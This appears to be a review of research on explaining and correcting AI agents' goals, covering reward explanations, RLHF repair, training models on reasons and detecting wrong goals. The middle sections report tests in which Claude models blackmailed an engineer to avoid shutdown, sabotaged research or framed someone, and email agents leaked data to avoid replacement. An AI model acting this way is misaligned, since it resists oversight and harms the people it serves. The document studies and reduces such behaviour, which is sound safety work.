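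In her thesis, Sanneman extended the experiments to people doing several tasks at once and to teams of agents. She found that the right abstraction depends on the subject, the situation and the user. Choosing the groups by hand for every user would therefore be slow.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate the groups automatically. Their method looks for groups Z that maximise

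I(Y; Z) − λI(X; Z)

where I(Y; Z) is how much the groups reveal about the reward Y, and I(X; Z) is how much detail they keep about the original features X, both measured in bits. A larger λ produces simpler explanations.

Suppose a robot crosses eight equally common kinds of ground, with rewards of 9, 10, 10, 11, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Specifying the exact kind takes three bits. If the robot instead calls the first four "good, worth about 10" and the others "bad, worth about 2", it needs only one bit to give the label, and a person who relies on these labels will be wrong about the reward by 0.75 on average.

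In experiments on navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported a higher workload when explanations contained more bits of detail. When the errors in the reward were larger, people understood its features less well. In the grid task, they also had a poorer understanding of how the agent should act. Sanneman and colleagues did not find this effect on understanding the agent's actions in the colour task, which they link to its more complicated pictures. A designer can therefore use the amount of detail and the size of the reward error to adjust an explanation before testing it on people, although a good abstraction can still fail if the display is confusing.

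People can know a reward function exactly and still not foresee what an agent will learn from it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The agent moved around a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. Its task was to avoid hunger, but it could not eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions.

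When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking, they were right 93 per cent of the time. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95 per cent.

If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the reward function and the expert rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. If they rank the other five pairs among these four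 options in the same order as the reward function, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The score may be less useful in practice than it appeared in the experiment. The expert's ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the trained agents, so it was reliable by design. A real expert would need time to rank the trajectories and might rank some wrongly.

These results don't contradict the finding that direct information works well. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* measured how well people understood the reward, whereas Muslimani and colleagues asked people to predict its consequences. A tester using REVEALE needs to do both, and people without technical training may find it even harder to identify an agent's goal.

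### Repairing a language model after training

Language models also learn from a reward that may be wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a large neural network, so it has no short list of weights for a person to inspect.

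*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains a bad response by finding the human comparisons that led to it. Some of these comparisons may be mistakes. In one dialogue from the training data, a person asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The preferred response refers vaguely to "this page", while the rejected one names the Seller Central page and several other resources. Other comparisons may be sensible for the original request but misleading for a different one.

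The reward model turns every response into a list of numbers, φ, before calculating its score. For each comparison, the method subtracts the numbers for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. It then looks for a small group of comparisons whose differences have a weighted average equal to the numbers for the bad response:

φ(bad) = Σ ωᵢ[φ(preferredᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ)]

The ωᵢ are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the reward model learned to score the preferred responses well above the rejected ones, the bad response will also get a high score, which would explain why the language model produced it. The search starts with the closest comparison and keeps adding the next closest until a weighted average matches the bad response exactly. If no weighted average can, the method uses the nearest point that a weighted average can reach.

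The argument is weaker for comparisons that the reward model never fitted. A mislabelled comparison may conflict with hundreds of correct ones, and the model may have learned to score the response labelled "preferred" lower than the other.

Once it has found the comparisons, the method reverses their effect by training the reward model to assign them a lower probability. It then trains the language model on the new reward, but only for the prompts that had received bad responses. For the other prompts, it penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Deleting the comparisons and starting again would take much more computation and also remove whatever they had contributed to good responses.

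Liu and colleagues tried this on dialogue and summarisation, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters (small by current standards). For each task, they labelled the model's responses to 500 set-aside prompts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They then used GPT-4 to compare the model's responses on a separate test set with those it gave before any human-feedback training. One small dialogue model won 68.0 per cent of these comparisons before the repair and 78.5 per cent afterwards. Across eight combinations of model, task and training method, the gain ranged from 4 to 13 percentage points.

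Liu and colleagues also compared the repaired models with the unrepaired ones. The repaired version of the same dialogue model won 79.1 per cent of the time on prompts that had received unsatisfactory responses, and 70.8 per cent of the time on all 500 prompts. The researchers suggest that the repair may have slightly damaged some good responses. The lower figure doesn't establish this, because good responses that stayed equally good would also pull the average towards 50 per cent.

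An automatic scorer labelled the responses, using a threshold that people had helped to set, and was later one of the two judges. That could favour the repaired models, though GPT-4, the other judge, also preferred them. Liu and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that the explanations are accurate, but it is better evidence that the repair works, since extra training on the prompts with bad responses could help even if the method had picked some of the wrong comparisons.

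In this method, the explanation goes straight to the training algorithm. Nobody has to read it, so it is practical to trace hundreds of bad responses. But the algorithm treats a labelling error and a sensible preference the same way once it has linked them to a bad response. A person who read the comparisons could correct the error and keep the preference.

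## What can an agent learn from the reasons behind a rule or a choice?

In the methods described so far, the agent explains itself and a person corrects it. A person or developer can also explain a choice to the agent, which then learns from both the choice and the reason for it.

A reason can tell an agent which feature of an example mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. The person is always shown a large red box and a small blue one, and always prefers the large red one. Because size and colour always go together, as pedestrians and dogs did in the self-driving car's recordings, the robot may learn to prefer red boxes. The reason "because it's large" would tell another person that size mattered and colour didn't.

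The robot still has to connect the word "large" with what it sees. The method that Hwang and colleagues propose, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory τ as a list of numbers, φ(τ). A ready-made language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length, θ and ψ. The reward is the weighted sum φ(τ)·θ, as in a linear reward function. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

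φ∥(τ) = (φ(τ)·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

Training pushes the first part to account for the person's preference. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the reward from the remainder. Suppose ψ is (1, 0), θ is (1, 1), and the robot represents lifting the large red box as (2, 3) and lifting the small blue one as (1, 1). Lifting the red box then gets a reward of 5, and lifting the blue one gets 2. Only 1 point of that 3-point lead comes from the reason, and the other 2 come from the remainder, which may be encoding colour, so training shrinks them.

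This arithmetic alone would not stop the robot from storing colour in the direction of the reason, but repeating the same reason in different tasks helps. In simulated tests, the larger of two cubes was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it somewhere. The reason in both tasks was "the cube is larger", which matched the cube's size each time but did not match a single colour.

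Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons scored the right trajectory higher 60 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for ReCouPLe. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe's figure was 78 per cent. A simpler method, which trained the model to score the preferred trajectory higher on the stated reason, reached 62 per cent, so a reason may help little if the agent uses it badly.

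### Pointing at what matters

People can also give a reason by pointing. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), trainers watched recordings of an agent playing a video game, judged its actions as good or bad, and marked the objects that mattered, such as the cars ahead in a driving game. The software blurred everything else and trained the agent to value each action the same way in the blurred and original pictures.

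With a simulated trainer, the agent learned to play Pong well from about 35 per cent fewer samples than an agent that received only the judgements. Blurring or cropping the pictures regardless of what the trainer had marked did not help and sometimes made the agent worse. This suggests that the agent benefited from knowing what was relevant rather than from seeing more varied pictures.

Guan and colleagues also tried the method with human trainers on the driving game, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also had to mark objects and 2,405 when they did not, but the agent learned more when they marked objects. The software highlighted the cars and lanes automatically, so trainers mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The experiment included only three runs of each method.

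In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among several objects, for example the only green one. During training, the agents also had to predict an explanation, in words, of what they were looking at or why their choice was right or wrong. Nobody told the agents how to use these explanations, and they received none during testing.

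In one experiment, the correct object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only shape or only texture chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, although the rewards had been identical.

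The explanations helped most when they responded to what the agent had just done. Those that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less, and those chosen at random from other rooms didn't help. Giving the agent explanations to read, without making it predict them, didn't help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input, but has to learn something to make a prediction.

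### Teaching Claude why

The agents in these experiments needed many similar explanations because they had to learn what the words meant while they learned the task. A language model has already learned what the words mean. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used reasons to correct a serious fault in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

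Most of the models' safety training had been ordinary conversations, without the tools an agent uses. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they learned from their original training text, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AIs. They tested for this with three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average.

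The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in the new transcripts, but it discussed its ethics and values more. In one, it considers altering performance data, notes that this would falsify records, and decides to object openly to the measure instead. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

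| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (millions of tokens) | Misalignment rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, correct behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, correct behaviour with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more transcripts | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | not stated | 19 |

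The smallest dataset did as well as the largest, even though it was much less like the test. In the advice transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, explains that operators, executives and perhaps regulators should help decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

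To produce these transcripts, Claude wrote a dilemma, improved it, and answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it more closely. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out the improvement of the dilemmas instead gave a rate of 2 per cent, which was higher than with the full process but within the margin of error.

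Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user can read. They turned off extended thinking for all of these datasets, so training did not teach the model what to write in a private reasoning trace.

The advice dataset also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. The broader result matters because a model can learn to pass a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

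### The same examples, with different reasons

A developer can also teach the reasons before giving any examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a stage, called midtraining, between a language model's initial training on general text and its training on example conversations. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents about its "model spec", which sets out how it should behave and why.

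In one experiment, two copies of a small model were trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

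Li and colleagues then used midtraining to reduce misbehaviour in a more realistic test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. Midtraining and example conversations together reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another, far more than either stage did alone.

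They also compared reasons with more detailed rules, using three versions of a spec that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third added subrules instead of explanations and was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing one error, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In the older of the two models, this error appeared in 20 per cent of cases with only the rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

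Li and colleagues call the cheese experiment a toy demonstration. They also found that one model did about as well without midtraining as with it when trained on enough example conversations that included reasoning traces. Midtraining may add little when a model also gets extensive training in reasoning, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference, since both versions had almost stopped misbehaving.

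Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. Documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American whatever cheese it prefers. To show that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese examples, T, the strength of a value in the model's answers, has to satisfy

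[T(documents, cheese) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheese only) − T(neither)] > 0

If the cheese examples raised the pro-American score from 0.40 to 0.45 in a model that had not read the documents, and from 0.50 to 0.70 in one that had, the result would be 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values. They found a clearly positive result in six of the twelve cases, a marginal one in one and no significant effect in five. In Llama, the kind of model that Li and colleagues had used, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. Most of these results come from a single training run each, so some of the variation could be chance.

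### When examples contradict the reasons

Real training data contains mistakes, like the mislabelled comparison about selling on Amazon. Baines and colleagues tested how well a motive taught in midtraining survives such mistakes. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who aim to follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then learned from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

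When the charter and the lowest cost later pointed to different crews, a large model taught to follow the charter did so 90 per cent of the time, and one taught to minimise cost chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Retraining both models after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13 per cent and 46 per cent.

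This reversal is understandable, because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and they all favoured the same one. The documents also presented following the charter as the clerk's purpose without arguing that its rules were good, so the experiment tested a stated motive more than a convincing reason. It is still worrying that the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, because a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

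Reasons gave some protection in the email-agent test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the good examples with bad ones, misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent in a model with midtraining and from 44 to 65 per cent in the same model without it. The model with midtraining still misbehaved much less often, but the bad examples raised both rates by a similar amount.

Later training can also weaken the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including why they avoided the alternative. After further training to reason about mathematics and code, the model did not behave consistently better in realistic tests than one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefits of documents about Claude's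 constitution survived further reinforcement learning. However, they used different documents, and their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic's result therefore does not show that the benefits would survive training that rewards only success at other tasks.

### Separating the reasons from better examples

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrations alone. Their results fit that conclusion, but the comparison between 15 and 3 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. A sample response from the less effective set also gives a reason, though a much shorter one. The assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The extra instructions could also have changed the responses' tone, how cautious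 they were and which alternatives the assistant considered.

The rewriting step raises the same difficulty, because Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, which might have meant explaining more, giving different advice or both. The fall from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but not which of these changes caused the drop. The amount of data is less likely to explain it, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results on a subset of the honeypot comparisons after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

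Patterns that have nothing to do with the reasons can also affect what a model learns. Google DeepMind researchers adapted these methods to train Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Early versions trained on documents also got better at listing the desired traits before they started to behave accordingly.

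The game-playing experiments had stronger controls. Lampinen and colleagues compared relevant explanations with irrelevant ones, and Guan and colleagues compared blurring guided by the trainer with blurring that wasn't. A similar test for language models would keep the advice the same but replace the good reasons with equally well-written ones that don't support the decision. The comparison between explanations and subrules comes closest to this because its specs were the same length, and both additions helped.

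Teaching a model reasons is probably not the only way to get it to behave well in unfamiliar situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour also improved outside the areas used for training. Nobody has compared teaching reasons with rewarding traits on the same model and tests.

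The tests are narrow. The most striking results for Claude come from three kinds of honeypot, and those for midtraining come from tests of an email agent facing replacement. In all of them, the right answer is fairly clear to an outside observer. The tests don't show whether a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong would handle a family's competing demands on a calendar any better. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Training a model on approved explanations may also make its explanations less informative about what causes its behaviour.

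### From a developer's reasons to a user's

Almost none of the reasons in these experiments came from a user. Claude wrote the reasons used to train Claude, guided by Anthropic's constitution, and programs generated the reasons for the odd-one-out agents and for ReCouPLe. People took part in Guan and colleagues' work, but they gave their input by marking objects on a screen.

A developer can refine thousands of explanations before training begins, but a user is more likely to give a single reason once and leave something out. Someone might tell the coffee robot that they prefer one path "because the cup stays upright", when they also like it because it avoids the laptop. The stricter version of ReCouPLe would treat the stated reason as the whole explanation and train the robot to rate the paths as equal in every other respect, including their distance from the laptop. The looser version only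 requires the stated reason to account for more of the preference than everything else does. Hwang and colleagues found that the looser version worked better on some tasks with more varied reasons, and they acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

A user's reason may also apply more narrowly than a developer's. When a user tells the calendar assistant that they declined Friday meetings because of a course, the assistant should update what it assumes about this user's Fridays. It shouldn't conclude that everyone who declines meetings is taking a course, or that this user will always put courses before work. A language model can take such a remark into account during a conversation without retraining, but these experiments measured what models learned from large training sets, not how well they interpret a single reason from a user.

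## Can people tell from an explanation that an agent has the wrong goal?

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can give an agent a better reason or a better reward, and they have little cause to check when the agent's score is high.

### The agent that ignored the ball

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents could learn to play it well by tracking the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the computer opponent always follows the ball, with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

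The researchers found the shortcut by building an agent that decides in stages a person can read, which they call concept bottlenecks. The first stage turns the picture into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second calculates relations, such as the distance between two objects. The last stage uses only these facts to choose an action. It starts as a small neural network that learns by playing, which the researchers then convert into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether an object is more than 15 pixels away. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles to choose where to move.

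To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of their agent and of ordinary neural-network agents fell to about the level of random play. To fix this, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained without it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

Saliency maps, a more common kind of explanation, would have hidden the fault. The maps of the ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would expect a good player to watch, but did not show how the agents used them.

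The agent's reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points for winning rallies. Delfosse and colleagues still call this goal misalignment, because the agent had learned to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The self-driving car that had never seen an unaccompanied dog had a similar problem.

Such shortcuts are common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 17 Atari games in about 30 ways, most of which should have made them easier. In a game about crossing a road, for example, they stopped all the cars. Every type of agent did worse on the altered games overall. Agents with concept bottlenecks lost the least, about 20 per cent of their score, so being readable did not stop them from learning shortcuts. In Pong, the researchers who had built the agent still had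 to read the tree to see what was wrong with it.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Most users cannot rebuild an agent to make it easier to understand, and may see only what it does. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, infer an agent's intentions from observations alone. They test this in Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it.

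A person first chooses a simple way to describe each situation, such as what the agent is holding and whether the pot is full. From recordings of many games, a program counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. These counts make up the policy graph. The person then proposes "desires" that might explain the behaviour. A desire d consists of a set of situations and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in any of them. The desire to serve soup, for example, is to hand over the soup when standing at the service counter with it. The agent's intention to fulfil d from situation s is

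I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last situation in p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire, except paths on which it has already done so. P(p) is the probability that the agent follows that path, and the other term is the probability that it then takes the action that fulfils the desire. Suppose an agent holding an onion walks to the pot 80 per cent of the time and, once there, adds the onion 90 per cent of the time. If it otherwise never cooks, its intention to cook is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

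The person also sets a commitment threshold, which the value must reach before the program attributes an intention to the agent. In the example, the program attributes an intention to cook at a threshold of 0.5, but no intention at 0.8. A lower threshold lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations are wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore report both how much of the time the agent has an attributed intention and how often it goes on to fulfil it. In their best example, with a threshold of 0.5, the agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it 91 per cent of the time. In a different kitchen, agents that mostly delivered soup had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they spent much of the game apparently idle.

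A graph can show a problem that the score doesn't. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player earned about 102 points on average with that partner, while a pair that included a random player earned about 4. But the graph showed that the trained agent never reached a situation in which it could cook or serve anything, so the imitation human was doing all the cooking and serving.

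The method can only test desires that somebody has thought of. If an agent has a goal that nobody proposed, the graph will show a stretch of behaviour with no intention, but such a gap could also have an innocent cause. In one recording, an 80-step gap appeared because the agent was waiting for its partner to pass a plate.

A low intention value is also ambiguous because, as Montese (2026) notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, it combines how much the agent is trying to fulfil a desire with how feasible the desire is. Suppose one agent always heads for the pot but finds the way blocked 70 per cent of the time, while another has a clear path but takes it only 30 per cent of the time. If both always add the onion when they arrive, both have an intention of 0.3. Montese proposes comparing this value with the highest the agent could reach by choosing its actions perfectly, which is 0.3 for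 the first agent and 1 for the second. This comparison shows that the first agent is doing all it can and that the second may not want to cook.

Even this comparison could not distinguish between goals that look almost identical in practice, such as following the ball and following the opponent's paddle in an ordinary game of Pong.

### Can people name the goal?

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people whether they found them clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether they can use it. They recommend questions with answers that researchers can check:

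- **What will the agent do next?** This is easy to test, but a single action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of them.
- **What is its overall goal?** Researchers can train several agents on different reward functions and ask which one a person is looking at.
- **What is it trying to do over the next few steps?** This suits long tasks, although there is no agreed way to establish the right answer.
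- **What would have to change for it to act differently?** People can choose from a list of changes or edit the situation themselves. The test is less useful if the explanation already contains the answer.

They also suggest timing people's answers, while warning that the results are noisy.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's overall goal from an explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One agent learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and the ghosts that these make vulnerable, another to survive, and the last to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of what an agent was doing, and chose its goal from the four, so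 guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct, all answers (per cent) | Correct, "very confident" answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7 | 20.8 |
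| Saliency map | 22.5 | 24.4 |

Participants did better than chance on every goal only when they saw the videos. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified half the time. They could recognise it from the minus signs because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

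Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they were right. Those who saw videos tended to be right more often when they were more confident, but those who saw descriptions of the next action did worse than chance when they were "very confident". Participants rated their understanding of the descriptions and the videos almost equally, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. A developer who relied on these ratings could easily choose the less effective explanation.

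Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes played badly, which would make any goal harder to recognise. In other ways the test was easier than real life, since participants knew that the right answer was one of four, whereas someone inspecting a real agent may never have imagined the goal it has learned. Given the success of the videos, people might learn more from watching an agent than from most explanations of it, but Towers and colleagues did not compare the explanations with ordinary footage of the agents playing.

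### Finding out why an agent failed

People did better when they could compare what the agent encountered with what it needed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons with a world model, the part of some agents that predicts what will happen after an action. If a user says what the agent should have done, the world model can predict the result. Singh and colleagues added a second model that works backwards from this result to generate a picture of how the world would have had to look beforehand for the agent to take the action the user wanted.

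The researchers tested these pictures on 70 people, who didn't need to be experts in AI. The participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game with strange recipes, which could include lava or milk straight from a cow. Each time, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt, and 37 people also saw what the agent would have expected at each snapshot. Everyone then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

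Participants who saw the generated pictures found the cause 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for those who didn't. They also reported a lower workload and took no longer. The hardest case was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, which 27 per cent of those with the pictures identified, compared with 3 per cent of those without.

This is strong evidence that the pictures helped people understand the failures, but the agents did not have the wrong goal. They were trying to make coffee, and the researchers had trained them to depend on a fixed layout so that small changes would make them fail. The researchers also made sure that one snapshot showed the moment when the agent went wrong, which a real user might have to find without help.

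Singh and colleagues suggest that users could apply what they learn by changing the agent's surroundings, though they did not test this. For example, if a robot will not pick up a pallet because of its colour, someone could repaint the pallet. That would help a user who cannot retrain the robot, but the robot's choices would still depend on colour.

### Choices the user never made

Agents built on language models usually get their goal in a sentence or two and have to settle the remaining details themselves. The user may not know there was anything to decide. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing or vague information. When the goal was unclear, they completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions, in some cases because they stopped to ask for what they needed. When a constraint was unclear, they completed only 2.1 points fewer, but the share of runs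 that complied with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The user then receives finished work that looks fine but breaks a constraint. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that write research reports. When a question is incomplete, they may give a well-cited answer to a different question, usually without signalling that anything was missing.

An agent could ask about every detail before starting, but that would defeat much of the purpose of delegating the task. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the agent finish and then showing the user which other choices it could have made. In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent reports the price for state residents, and the teacher confirms it on the website. But some of the children live out of state, so the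 class faces a surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's work did not help because every step was correct, and the teacher needed to know that the price depended on residency.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Participants estimated the answer to a research question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They then saw results labelled as AI-generated and estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for another three or nine, with a chart of the choices behind each. All the analyses were defensible, but they gave very different answers, and the single analysis always gave the highest or lowest.

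The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 10, sees a result of 20 and then revises their estimate to 18 gives that result a weight of 0.8. Seeing several analyses lowered this weight by 0.28 on average and brought people's final estimates closer to the middle of the possible results. People who saw several analyses also spent 138 seconds longer on the task and found it more demanding. Nine analyses may have worked slightly better than three, but the difference was uncertain.

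Without help, people seldom thought of alternative analyses. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific change to the variables or the statistical model. Two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses. However, a couple worried that it would let researchers pick whichever result they liked, and one participant chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

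These results support showing alternatives when a single answer would be misleading, but they don't establish that the teacher would have spotted the problem. The participants had no private information like the children's addresses, so the experiment could not test whether people notice a choice that conflicts with their own needs. The alternatives also came from human experts, whereas a real agent would have to work out which of its choices mattered, and there may be a lot of them. *Atlas* (2026) shows users which directions a research agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and why. The average run took 84 minutes and contained 22 postponed options and six rejected ones.

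### Catching a choice while the agent works

Users can also review an agent's choices before it finishes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar. While the main agent works, another language model reads its reasoning trace and code and lists decisions the user never specified. If someone asks for an app to organise a potluck dinner, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. It also suggests features, and the user can discuss any of this with Sidecar without interrupting the agent.

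Sixteen people made video clips or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else, and intervened. In the session without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

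With Sidecar, participants felt they made more progress while waiting, and they spent 13 per cent of the waiting time in other browser tabs, down from 35 per cent. But their median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. They spent some of this effort thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and some working out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Which decisions were worth showing also depended on the person. A designer had no interest in the agent's choice of algorithm but wanted to know where it had got its spacing and fonts.

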